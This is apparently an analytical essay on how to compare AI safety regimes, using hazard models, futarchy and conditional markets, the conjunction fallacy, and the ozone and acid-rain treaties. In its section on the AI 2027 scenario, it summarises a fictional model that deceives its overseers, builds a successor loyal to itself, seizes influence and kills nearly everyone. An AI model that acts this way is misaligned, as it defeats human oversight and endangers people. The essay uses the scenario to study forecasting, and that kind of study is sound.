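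In their December 2025 reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they never proposed causing accidents. They also argue that accident leveraging doesn't amount to allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense, even if it makes them more likely. They think you allow an accident in that sense when, for example, people would ordinarily expect you to help and you know you could have prevented it. This is a fair defense of someone who drafts a treaty in case of an accident. It is less convincing for a legislator who votes against a safety rule because accidents might be useful, since preventing them is part of her job.

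### What if the climber stops?

Halting AI development is also a safety measure, but the comparison premise is false for a permanent halt. If AI never becomes more powerful, its first failure can't happen at a higher level of power. Cappelen and colleagues might well agree, since they list a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Their argument is about safety measures that let AI keep becoming more powerful.

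A licensing rule could be either kind of measure. If inspectors approve any model with good enough safeguards, companies that improve their safeguards can keep building more powerful models. But a rule that denies a licence to every model above a certain level is a halt, at least for the developers it covers.

A temporary pause is harder to classify because of what researchers might learn during it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI risk as a hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If F is how capable AI is, F′ is how fast it is improving and S is what people have learned about safety, the hazard is

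λ = [h(F) + k(F)F′]e^(−S),

where h(F) is the danger from having AI at that level and k(F) is the danger from each further step. During a pause, F′ is zero, so only h(F) is left. It doesn't vanish, because a climber can also fall while standing still. But S keeps growing. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later level by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

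*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) quotes a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The total hazard is then ln 4, or about 1.39, because the chance of escaping catastrophe is e^(−1.39) = 0.25. If researchers first spent a year on safety, and this multiplied the hazard by 0.36, the total would fall to about 0.5 and the risk to about 39%, ignoring any danger during the year itself. The paper notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so the factor of 0.36 is an assumption.

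*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, counts the hazard only until AI outperforms top experts. It assumes that the danger then ends, for example because an AI that people still control could help align its successors. Cappelen and colleagues assume that AI will fail sooner or later. If they are right, a pause that teaches people how to delay failure makes the eventual failure worse, because AI will be more powerful when it happens. If the danger ends, the same pause could help people get through it safely. The effect of a safety measure therefore depends more on whether the danger ends than on whether the measure is a pause or a safeguard.

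### What to compare along a path

Some paths have no first disaster. Vredenburgh distinguishes decisive risks, which strike all at once, such as nuclear war, from accumulative ones, which build up gradually. If competition with AI slowly made people poorer over a century, there might never be a single event that killed 10,000 people, so a comparison of first failures would miss the harm.

Even when there are distinct disasters, someone who compares only the first ones can reach the wrong verdict. Suppose that a small AI accident in the 2030s would frighten governments into adopting stricter rules, which would reduce the later risk of catastrophe from 24% to 16%. Without licensing, the accident has a 50% chance of happening. Licensing reduces that to 10%:

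| | Chance of a small accident | Later risk after an accident | Later risk without one | Overall risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licensing | 50% | 16% | 24% | 20% |
| Licensing only prevents small accidents | 10% | 16% | 24% | 23% |
| Licensing also makes later models safer | 10% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 15% |

If licensing only prevented small accidents, it would increase the risk of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points, because governments would lose a warning. To reach the usual figure of 15%, licensing must also reduce the later risk by about 35%, whether or not there is an accident. A reduction of about 14% would be enough to offset the 3-point increase.

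In the last row, licensing prevents a quarter of all catastrophes, but someone who looked only at the first failure would reject it. Without licensing, the first failure is a catastrophe about 19% of the time and otherwise a small accident. With licensing, it is a catastrophe about 58% of the time, mainly because there are far fewer small accidents.

The size of each disaster also matters. If a small accident does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe does 1,000, expected harm is about 200 units without licensing and 151 with the version of licensing in the last row. Almost all of the difference comes from the catastrophe, so an error of a few percentage points in the later risk would matter more than all the harm from small accidents.

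Some holists think the benefits of AI outweigh even an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every possible benefit has a matching possible harm, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. But that doesn't show the two are equally likely or equally large, and delaying benefits still counts against licensing. Suppose AI progress would bring benefits worth 5 units a year. Licensing could then delay them by almost ten years before the loss outweighed the reduction in risk. A delay may also postpone the catastrophe in the paths where one still happens, which makes licensing look somewhat better because people get more years of life first.

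## Can forecasters estimate what a regime would change?

Comparing whole paths requires many probabilities, such as the chance of a small accident and the risk that remains after one. A new technology has few records from which to estimate them, so people ask forecasters. Even if forecasters estimate with perfect accuracy how likely a catastrophe is if the legislature adopts licensing and how likely one is if it doesn't, the difference between the two estimates may not be the effect of licensing.

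### A conditional forecast is not an effect

A conditional forecast is a probability for an outcome given that something else happens, such as the adoption of a law. Suppose nobody outside the legislature knows whether AI is dangerous or mild. Licensing cuts the risk by a quarter in either case, but legislators have some idea of the danger and are more likely to act when it is high:

| | AI is dangerous | AI is mild |
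|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 50% | 50% |
| Risk without licensing | 30% | 10% |
| Risk with licensing | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| Chance that the legislature adopts licensing | 80% | 20% |

The average risk is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20% without licensing and 0.5 × 22.5 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 15% with it. Licensing therefore lowers the average risk by the usual 5 percentage points.

Now take a forecaster who knows everything in the table except which case is the real one. The overall chance of adoption is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the legislature adopts licensing, the probability that AI is dangerous rises to

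(0.5 × 0.8)/0.5 = 0.8,

and if the legislature doesn't, it falls to (0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.2. Her two forecasts are

risk given adoption = 0.8 × 22.5 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 19.5%,

risk given non-adoption = 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14%.

Licensing seems to add 5.5 percentage points of risk, although it reduces the risk in both cases. The forecasts are accurate, since over many such legislatures catastrophes would follow 19.5% of adoptions and 14% of non-adoptions. But the difference between these rates doesn't measure the law's effect.

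We can find where the 5.5 points come from by asking what the risk would have been without licensing in the worlds that adopt it. That is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26%. Then

19.5 − 14 = (19.5 − 26) + (26 − 14) = −6.5 + 12.

The −6.5 is the effect of licensing in the worlds that adopt it. The effect is larger than 5 because those worlds are more often dangerous. The +12 measures how much more dangerous the adopting worlds were to begin with, and is not an effect of licensing.

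How misleading the forecasts are depends on how closely adoption follows danger. If the legislature adopts licensing with probability q when AI is dangerous and 1 − q when it is mild, the difference between the two forecasts, in percentage points, is

(7.5 + 15q) − (30 − 20q) = 35q − 22.5.

At q = 0.5, adoption is no evidence about the danger, and the difference equals the true effect of −5 points. Licensing looks harmful once q exceeds about 0.64. The error can also make the law look more effective than it is. If companies with dangerous products lobby so hard that q is only 0.2, the difference is −15.5 points, about three times the real effect.

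### Betting on decisions

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government that would use conditional forecasts to choose policies. As *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes it, citizens would decide democratically what they want and how to measure it. People would then bet on which policies would best achieve it, and the government would follow the bets.

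The bets take place in conditional prediction markets. One contract might pay a dollar if there is an AI catastrophe by 2040, provided the legislature adopts licensing this year. If the legislature doesn't, traders get their money back. A second contract works the same way but applies only if the legislature rejects licensing. If traders were as well informed as the forecaster above, the first contract would sell for 19.5 cents and the second for 14 cents. A government that chose the option with the lower price would then reject licensing, even though licensing makes its citizens safer.

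The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made this objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), using the example of Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, considering whether to fire Elon Musk. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would slightly raise the share price, but have also heard a rumour that Denholm hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumour would probably be true, and she might go on to damage Tesla to destroy his wealth. The price conditional on firing Musk could then be low even though firing him would help the company. A market on the risk of nuclear war if President Trump declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine would have the same problem, because the declaration would also be evidence about his mood and what else he might do.

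In causal inference notation, the market estimates P(A | B), the probability of A when we learn that B happened, but the board needs P(A | do(B)), the probability of A if someone brings B about. Dynomight compares the market price to the finding that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. Those with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest the vitamin itself does little.

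The point dates back to at least 2002, when Hanson's slides for a talk, *Conditional Markets*, listed "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. Dynomight credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with the first fully general statement of the point. The post includes an example in which a society run by futarchy makes the wrong decision.

### Can the market make the decision itself?

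If the board promised to do whatever the prices favoured, Denholm's private motives would no longer affect the decision, so firing Musk would reveal nothing about them. Dynomight argues that the prices still wouldn't measure the effect of firing him, because the market's own decision carries information.

Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, so the average is 40%. A contract pays a dollar for heads, but someone will first scan the coin and cancel the bet, with a full refund, if heads is less likely than tails. It is worth paying up to 60 cents for this contract, because the bet only goes ahead if the coin has a 60% chance of heads. A market can act like an imperfect scanner, since other traders may find out things you don't know.

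This can even reverse the order of two options. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Whoever runs the market will flip the coin with the higher price. A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse, A will be flipped instead, and they will get a refund. Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, who were told that he would reveal which kind of coin B was a day before the markets closed. According to Dynomight's account, quoted in Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, everyone bid B far above A.

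Dynomight concedes that the prices were right by the time the market closed, after the truth about coin B had come out, but describes another version in which they need not be. Each day a random number from 1 to 30 decides what happens. On a 1 the market closes at once, on a 2 traders learn the truth about coin B, and otherwise nothing happens. The truth is therefore as likely as not to come out before the close. If x is the fair price of a contract on B before anyone knows, and B is the higher-priced coin, then

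x = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × x),

which gives x ≈ 0.74. The 0.41x is the refund. Since coin A sells for 60 cents, a market that closes early flips B.

The loss here is only one percentage point, but it can be much larger. If B has a probability p of being the heads coin, the same calculation gives x = 2p/(1 + p), which is above 0.60 whenever p is above about 0.43. So the market could choose a coin with a 43% chance of heads over one with a 60% chance. This is a counterexample to one commenter's claim on Dynomight's post that the best option will still have the highest price even if the prices of unlikely options are wrong. Here the market makes the wrong choice whenever it closes early.

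Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts would solve the problem. Suppose two traders agree about how often the market will cancel the bets and about everything that happens when it doesn't, and disagree only about what would have happened in the cancelled cases. Since both get refunds in those cases, any payout rule gives them the same expected return. They should therefore bid the same amount, even though their estimates of the policy's effect may be completely different.

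### Hanson's remedies

Hanson agrees that all these prices are biased and that it would be a mistake to base decisions on them. He calls the flaw minor because he thinks it requires a particular order of events: traders set prices, new information comes out, and then someone uses that information to decide. He gives another example in *Decision Selection Bias*, about a board choosing whether to dismiss its chief executive. A simplified version with invented share prices works like this:

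| | Share price if dismissed | Share price if kept | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 100 | 90 | Dismisses him |
| Case 2 | 120 | 125 | Keeps him |

If the two cases are equally likely, dismissing him is better on average, at 110 against 107.5. But the board knows which case is real and the traders don't. The traders expect a price of 100 if the board dismisses him and 125 if it keeps him, so market prices seem to favor keeping him. Hanson says he designed the example as a worst case and that such reversals are rare across the cases he examined.

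He recommends breaking the sequence. Decision-makers could publish what they know or trade in the market themselves. They could also give short notice of when they will decide, so that traders needn't worry about new information coming out in between. When the right moment is uncertain, as in the second coin market, he would hold a market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. Some decisions could also be made at random.

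For licensing, the first remedy might mean publishing the safety report that legislators rely on. Suppose the report is alarming 80% of the time when AI is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is mild. After an alarming report, everyone knows the chance of danger is 80%, and the forecasts should be 26% without licensing and 19.5% with it. After a reassuring report, they should be 14% and 10.5%. The effects are −6.5 and −3.5 points, which give the correct average of −5.

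Comparing forecasts under adoption and rejection works only if the decision reveals nothing beyond what the report does. If legislators always follow the report, they never reject the regime after an alarming one, and forecasters asked to assume such a rejection would have to guess what unusual circumstance caused it. Some of the uncertainty about the vote therefore has to come from causes unrelated to the danger, such as a legislator's illness before a close vote. This is another reason to base the comparison on a realistic run-up to adoption that ends in a narrow result.

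Letting insiders trade also has an obvious drawback, because a legislator with money in the market could vote for whichever option made her bets pay. And legislators decide on a law over months of bargaining, often with briefings that outsiders can't see, so it may be impossible to say when the prices should count.

Randomising the decision works best in theory. Hanson imagines a decision-maker who commits to roll two dice and, if both show a one, to flip a coin between the options. Prices conditional on that roll would match the true risks of 15% and 20%, because the coin flip does not depend on how dangerous AI is. But the organisers would cancel the bets 35 times out of 36, so traders would have little reason to research carefully. Few legislatures would also agree to decide a law about catastrophes at random.

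A cheaper version, which Hanson prefers, is to reject about 5% of accepted proposals at random. He says that this should give good estimates conditional on not adopting a proposal. One commenter asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself, and the licensing figures show that it would. Half of all legislatures reject licensing of their own accord, with a risk of 14%. Another 2.5% pass it and then lose the lottery, with a risk of 26%. Over both groups together, the risk given non-adoption is

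(0.5 × 14 + 0.025 × 26)/0.525 ≈ 14.6%,

which is hardly better than 14%. Traders who bet only on the lottery's losers would give 26%. Compared with the 19.5% for laws that survive the lottery, that gives −6.5 points, the correct effect for legislatures that want the law.

Dynomight and Hanson disagree less about the arithmetic than about what they are trying to show. When Dynomight asked whether Hanson was claiming that prices converge to the causal probability, Hanson replied that he took no position on which kind of conditional a decision needs and claimed only that traders and decision-makers should use the same one. That reply doesn't help a legislator who wants to know what her vote would cause. In Hanson's favour, a company with a fixed decision date and no secrets could probably avoid most of the bias. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* is less hopeful and argues that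 futarchy rests on confusing markets that only predict with markets that influence what they predict. Dynomight still sees some value in conditional markets and recommends treating them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to be read sceptically, which seems about right for AI laws.

Two difficulties would remain even if prices were unbiased. A contract that pays out after a catastrophe is worth nothing to a trader who doesn't expect to survive it. Forecasters can use a substitute, such as the number of serious AI incidents in the two years after the vote, but then someone has to estimate how incidents relate to catastrophes. Also, nobody can score the forecast for the option the legislature didn't take, so a forecaster with an excellent record on laws that passed may still be badly wrong about what would have happened without them.

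### Why detailed stories seem likely

An alternative to conditional forecasts is to ask forecasters to imagine the same legislature passing the bill in one case and rejecting it in the other, and to work out what would follow from each. They must then describe paths that nobody has seen, and their probabilities may become less reliable as they add detail.

A detailed story can't be more probable than a vaguer one that it implies. For any events A and B,

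P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because whenever both happen, A happens. People often break this rule, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested it on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the less probable event seem more than three times as likely.

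Dividing a possibility into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, also tends to raise people's estimates of its total probability. In Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), students estimated on average that 58% of deaths in the United States were due to natural causes. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Each named cause brings its own examples to mind, and people don't lower their estimates for the other causes enough to compensate.

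Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how experts on world politics judge alternative histories. In one experiment, experts estimated how the probability of a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 rose, and the probability of a more violent one fell, as the crisis went on. Some of them first divided the violent endings into more specific ones, separating fighting confined to the Caribbean from fighting that spread, few casualties from many, and conventional war from nuclear war. They gave violent endings a higher probability than the other experts did, and took longer to rule them out. Tetlock and Lebow warn that the more effort experts put into exploring counterfactual worlds, the more likely they are to assign too much probability to too many of them.

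Working through an alternative in detail may also help experts who would otherwise underestimate how likely it was. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts who were strongly committed to a general law of history, and who liked to have questions settled, tended to reject suggestions that things had nearly gone otherwise. For example, an expert who believes that nuclear deterrence works may conclude that the Cuban missile crisis was never going to end in war. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both why history turned out as it did and how it might not have, and then reconciling the answers.

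For a safety regime, the worst mistake is to unpack the risk on only one side of the comparison. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% without licensing and 15% with it. An advocate then asks her to estimate three catastrophes separately in the world without licensing, and she gives 9% to an engineered pandemic, 8% to a loss of control over AI and 7% to a seizure of power, for a total of 24%. If she leaves the other estimate at 15%, her estimate of licensing's effect grows from 5 points to 9, even though she has learned nothing about licensing. If she unpacks both sides and both estimates rise by a fifth, they become 24% and 18%, and the effect is 6 points, which is still too large but much closer to the original 5.

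She should also spell out the ways things could go well and check that all her probabilities add up to 100%. This prevents her from raising the probability of every story at once, but she still won't know which estimates were too high.

### What makes a counterfactual good?

A forecaster also needs some way to decide which imagined worlds deserve attention in the first place. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in a book on counterfactuals in world politics, proposed six criteria for telling plausible ones from implausible ones. Here they are with an application of each to licensing:

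| Criterion | What it requires | Applied to the licensing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and what outcome is at issue | The bill fails by one vote; count catastrophes before 2050 |
| Logical consistency | The principles that link the change to the outcome must fit each other and the change | Don't assume that regulators are both ignored and feared |
| Historical consistency | Rewrite as few well-established facts as possible | Keep the same companies, models and voters until the vote |
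| Theoretical consistency | Respect well-established theories | Use what economists know about how firms respond to regulation |
| Statistical consistency | Respect well-established statistical patterns | Check how often agencies enforce new rules strictly |
| Projectability | Derive predictions that someone can test elsewhere | If licensing drives AI firms abroad, look for the same in other licensed industries |

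The third is also called the minimal-rewrite rule. It rules out worlds that differ too much from ours, such as one in which Napoleon has missiles. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, accepts it as a working method, because the further a world is from ours, the fewer real cases there are to compare it with. But he denies that it always applies. If events would have gone differently without some factor, that factor helps to explain them, however far-fetched its absence would be. For example, it makes sense to ask what neural networks contributed to AI risk, even though imagining a world without them would mean rewriting decades of research history.

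The best-known dispute about logical consistency is over the economic historian Robert Fogel's claim that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century without railways. One argument for this claim was that someone would have invented the car engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention which implies cars would have arrived fifty years early should also imply that railways would have been invented. Critics of licensing could make the same mistake if they argue that, without the law, public alarm would have forced companies to test their models anyway. Public alarm that strong would probably have led to a law as well.

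Virmajoki thinks that this criterion can be too strict. If a car hit a wall at 100 kilometres an hour, we can ask what would have happened at 40 without finding a theory that explains the lower speed. We imagine the driver slowed down and keep the laws of physics the same. We can likewise suppose that a single vote went the other way. But the critics of licensing supposed that the law failed and also relied on public alarm to produce the tests, so they have to accept whatever else that alarm would have produced.

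A clear question also specifies what to hold fixed. Virmajoki asks what would have happened to Finland without the Winter War, the Soviet invasion of 1939. The answer depends on whether we assume that Finland would still have sided with Germany later, and either assumption makes for a sensible question. With licensing, a forecaster might assume that companies would keep their own testing teams, to find out what inspectors add. But a legislator needs an estimate that allows for companies closing those teams if the law would lead them to.

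Even good counterfactuals can conflict. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought can produce a set that supports its own theory. Virmajoki doesn't mind this, and suggests mapping the alternatives that each theory allows. He doubts that testing will eliminate many theories, since there are few clean historical tests and people have to make decisions about the future without waiting for them. For licensing, that would mean asking forecasters who expect companies to race and forecasters who expect them to be cautious, and reporting both groups' estimates. The six criteria help to reject careless stories, but a story that meets them all can still be improbable.

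### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, contains the most widely read pair of detailed paths for AI. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-4 is doing most of the company's AI research, and its safety team has found evidence that the model is misaligned. A whistleblower leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into one path for each choice.

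In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears losing its lead over China. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. The AI systems gain influence over the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside safety researchers. They catch the model deceiving them, shut it down and build more transparent systems. Humans stay in control, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

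This pair of worlds is useful for comparison because the history is identical until the committee's decision, the events before it make either choice believable, and very little history has to be changed to get from one world to the other. It also meets Tetlock and Belkin's demand for clarity better than most arguments about slowing down AI, where it is seldom clear who would slow down, when, or after what evidence.

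But the endings differ in much more than the pace of research. In the slowdown ending, the outside researchers arrive, the new models are easier to understand, and the American government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its domestic competitors, which helps it stay ahead of China while it works on safety. The technical work also succeeds in time. Some of these differences are consequences of the decision and belong in the comparison, but others are further decisions or good luck, which a committee that voted to slow down could not count on.

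Suppose, for illustration, that racing carries a 70% risk of catastrophe, and that slowing down prevents a catastrophe only if three further things go well, each with an independent 60% chance. The chance that all three go well is 0.6³, or about 22%, so slowing down reduces the risk from 70% to about 55%. That is a large reduction, but much smaller than a reader would infer from comparing only the two endings, in which racing leads to certain death and slowing down to survival.

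Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending from the same starting point by asking what would be most likely to leave humans in control. They don't claim that comparing the two endings measures the effect of slowing down. They say that they are trying to predict rather than recommend, and that they don't endorse the choices in either branch.

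The difference between the two endings shouldn't be treated as the effect of slowing down, mainly because of how the forecasters chose them. One ending is a plausible result of racing, and the other is a successful result of slowing down. A fair comparison would have used the result they thought most likely to follow a decision to slow down, even if it was also bad. They would still have needed to give the probability of each ending, since each is only one of many that were possible.

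The two endings are more useful as a source of questions. A forecaster could start at the committee's decision and estimate, with and without a slowdown, how likely outside researchers would be to catch a deceptive model within three months, how likely China would be to overtake OpenBrain, and how likely a safer model would be to be ready before that happens. Some of these estimates can draw on existing evidence, such as experiments in which researchers try to detect deception in models that others have trained to deceive. She would need to estimate each step given the ones before it and include the paths on which the slowdown fails.

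## What have comparisons of real safety regimes found?

A forecaster has to estimate what would happen both with and without a future safety regime. Researchers who study a past regime can use records to check what happened with it, but they still have to estimate what would have happened without it, and their results depend heavily on how they make that estimate.

### The ozone layer without its treaty

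Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit the production of CFCs and similar substances, and five later amendments ended most of that production.

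Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a "world avoided" in which production of these substances grows without limits by 3% a year from 1974. They compared it with a simulation in which production follows the Montreal Protocol. Both simulations use the same atmospheric model and the same increases in carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. In the world avoided, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Shortly before 2040, the global average falls below the level that scientists use to mark the edge of the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2065, the midday summer sun in the northern mid-latitudes burns fair skin in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

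Those percentages compare the world avoided with 1980, not with the same year under the treaty. This makes little difference for 2065, because the ozone layer should largely have recovered by then if countries keep to the treaty. It matters more for 2020, because ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere didn't peak until about 2002 even with the treaty, so part of the 17% loss also happened in the real world.

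The researchers could check the simulation that included the treaty against measurements. Satellite data implied about 3.6 parts per billion of chlorine in the upper stratosphere in 2006, falling by about 0.8% a year. The simulated level peaked at 3.4 parts per billion and fell at the same rate. Nobody can check the simulation without the treaty this way, but a second, simpler model gave very similar ozone losses after 2000.

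The chemistry is much better established than the 3% growth rate. That rate looks cautious, since CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year before 1974. But small differences in growth compound over 91 years. Production in 2065 would be about 4 times its 1974 level at 1.5% growth, about 15 times at 3%, and about 85 times at 5%. Other researchers who modelled a world without the treaty made different assumptions and got different dates for when chlorine in the stratosphere would have reached 9 parts per billion. Prather and colleagues estimated 2002, Newman and colleagues about 2019, and Morgenstern and colleagues about 2030.

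Newman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict how high chlorine and bromine levels would have gone, and they present their simulation as a range of levels to choose from. In the simulation, ozone falls roughly in proportion to the rise in chlorine and bromine. Someone who thinks only half of that rise would have happened can therefore expect about half the loss, which would be about a third of the ozone layer by 2065.

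The baseline also removes more than the treaty, because in the world avoided Molina and Rowland never give their warning. In the real world, according to Newman and colleagues, that warning led to the treaty, but it also led companies to switch to substitutes and change their technology. The simulation therefore estimates the combined effect of the science, the substitutes and the treaty. To isolate the treaty's effect, we would need to simulate a world in which the warning comes, scientists discover the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the negotiations then fail. In that world, some governments would probably have restricted CFCs on their own. It is especially hard to believe that everyone would have kept increasing production for decades after the summer sun became dangerous.

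Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh (2012), in *"World avoided" simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model*, chose a later point of divergence. Their two main simulations are identical except that, in one, the amount of these substances in the air grows by 3.5% a year from 1985. Both therefore include the 1974 warning and whatever restraint it had already produced. They used a different model of the atmosphere from the earlier study and found the same collapse of the ozone layer at about the same time. Because their growth rate leads to about the same levels later in the century as in that study, the agreement is good evidence of what those levels would do to ozone, but not that people would have let them get so high.

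Their model also includes an ocean that responds to changes in the atmosphere, so they could estimate the climate effects. Ozone-depleting substances are also greenhouse gases, and by 2070 the world avoided is over 2°C warmer in the tropics and 6°C warmer in the Arctic than at the start of the century. Carbon dioxide rises in both simulations, though, so some of that warming would presumably happen with the treaty too.

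Garcia and colleagues also simulated a world that stops all emissions in 2057, after the collapse. Ozone in the lower tropical stratosphere recovers within a few years, because the substances that destroy it there are short-lived. Methyl chloroform falls from 1.28 parts per billion in 2057 to about 0.1 in 2070. But CFC-12, which lasts about a century, falls only from 4.5 to 4.0, and much of the damage at the poles and the extra warming remain in 2070.

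This simulation suggests that even if countries would have acted separately a few decades later, the treaty still prevented damage that would have lasted for generations. The treaty added nothing if they would have acted just as early and firmly without it, but that seems unlikely, since each country would have paid for its own restraint while everyone shared the benefit. The simulations make a strong case that acting early was very valuable, but they can't show how much of that value came from the treaty, because that depends on what governments would have done without it.

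### A score between two imagined worlds

The formula that divides a regime's improvement by the improvement that was possible is part of the "Oslo-Potsdam solution", named after the cities where its inventors worked. Helm and Sprinz (1999) applied it to acid rain in Europe. Sulphur dioxide from one country's chimneys often comes down in another, so each country has too little reason to reduce its own emissions. Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, members promised to cut theirs by 30% between 1980 and 1993. Across 25 countries, including some that didn't sign, emissions actually fell by 49%. Helm and Sprinz estimated that they would have fallen by 41% without the regime and by 62% under a perfect one. The score is

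(actual − no regime) / (best attainable − no regime) = (49 − 41)/(62 − 41) = 8/21 ≈ 0.38.

They report 0.39, presumably from unrounded figures. For nitrogen oxides, covered by a separate protocol, the three figures are 14%, 11% and 21%, and they report a score of 0.31.

Helm and Sprinz based the 41% on interviews in ten countries. In each country, interviewers put standard questions to at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and universities. A specialist with long experience of the regime answered the same questions for every country, and where the answers differed, Helm and Sprinz took the average. The experts allowed for the collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe after 1989, which would have reduced emissions there with or without a treaty. For nitrogen oxides, Helm and Sprinz had only the specialist's estimates, and they advise caution about that result.

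The 62% comes from economic theory. Helm and Sprinz assumed that, without a regime, each country cuts emissions until removing the next tonne would cost more than the damage it does at home. If the experts are right about where a country would have stopped, and engineers know what removing the last tonne would have cost, we can infer how much the country cares about the damage. In the best attainable result, every country also counts the damage it does to its neighbours.

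So the two imagined worlds aren't independent. If the experts exaggerate what a country would have done alone, the method concludes that the country cares more about pollution than it does, and the best attainable result may be wrong too. Even if we hold that result at 62%, the score depends heavily on the baseline:

| Cut without the regime | Improvement due to the regime | Score |
|---|---|---|
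| 30% | 19 points | 0.59 |
| 41% (the experts' estimate) | 8 points | 0.38 |
| 45% | 4 points | 0.24 |
| 49% | 0 points | 0 |

The score also depends on how damage grows with pollution. Helm and Sprinz assumed that each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last. If each unit instead does the same harm, the best attainable cut rises to 76% and the score falls to 0.24, although the regime has achieved as much as before.

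Scores for single countries can be even more fragile. Switzerland would have cut its sulphur emissions by 55% on its own, and its best attainable cut was 56%. Because these figures are only one point apart, a one-point error changes the score by almost 1. Switzerland actually cut emissions by 71%, more than the supposed optimum, so Helm and Sprinz gave it a score of 1.

Oran Young made several objections to the method besides his complaint that it exaggerates what regimes contribute. Hovi and colleagues, whose work he was criticising, describe and answer them. Young argued that a game between countries may have several stable outcomes, so theory alone can't determine what would happen without a regime. Hovi and colleagues agree. He also objected that theory leaves out changes in population, the economy and technology. They accept this too, but reply that every theory in political science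 leaves things out and that Young hasn't offered a better one.

He charges the method with exaggeration because he thinks it assumes no cooperation at all without the regime. Some evidence suggests that this assumption would be too pessimistic. In laboratory games where each player does best by letting others pay for a shared benefit, purely selfish players would in theory contribute nothing, but on average players contribute 40–60% of their money in a single round. Hovi and colleagues reply that a theory can allow for players who care about more than money, and that the figures for sulphur came from experts who knew how much countries were already cooperating. This answers the charge that the method always assumes the worst case, but it also means that the result is only as good as the experts' judgment, which nobody can check against a Europe without the regime.

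Hovi and colleagues also argue that imprecise baselines can still support a comparison between regimes if the errors are similar. Similar errors may not change which regime did better, but they can change how much better it appears to have done. Suppose that both baselines for air pollution are two points too low. Two regimes that looked about equally effective then look very different, because the score for sulphur falls from 0.38 to 6/19, or 0.32, while the score for nitrogen oxides falls from 0.30 to 1/8, or 0.13.

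Young's most damaging objection may be that the score leaves out side effects. A regime could greatly reduce its target pollutant, do more harm than good overall, and still score close to 1. Hovi and colleagues accept that researchers should seriously consider including more kinds of effect, but prefer to refine the simple measure first. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, adds that the measure doesn't deal adequately with time. For example, if Europe would have reached the same 49% cut five years later without the regime, the regime would score 0.38 in 1993 and zero in 1998, despite five years of less acid rain.

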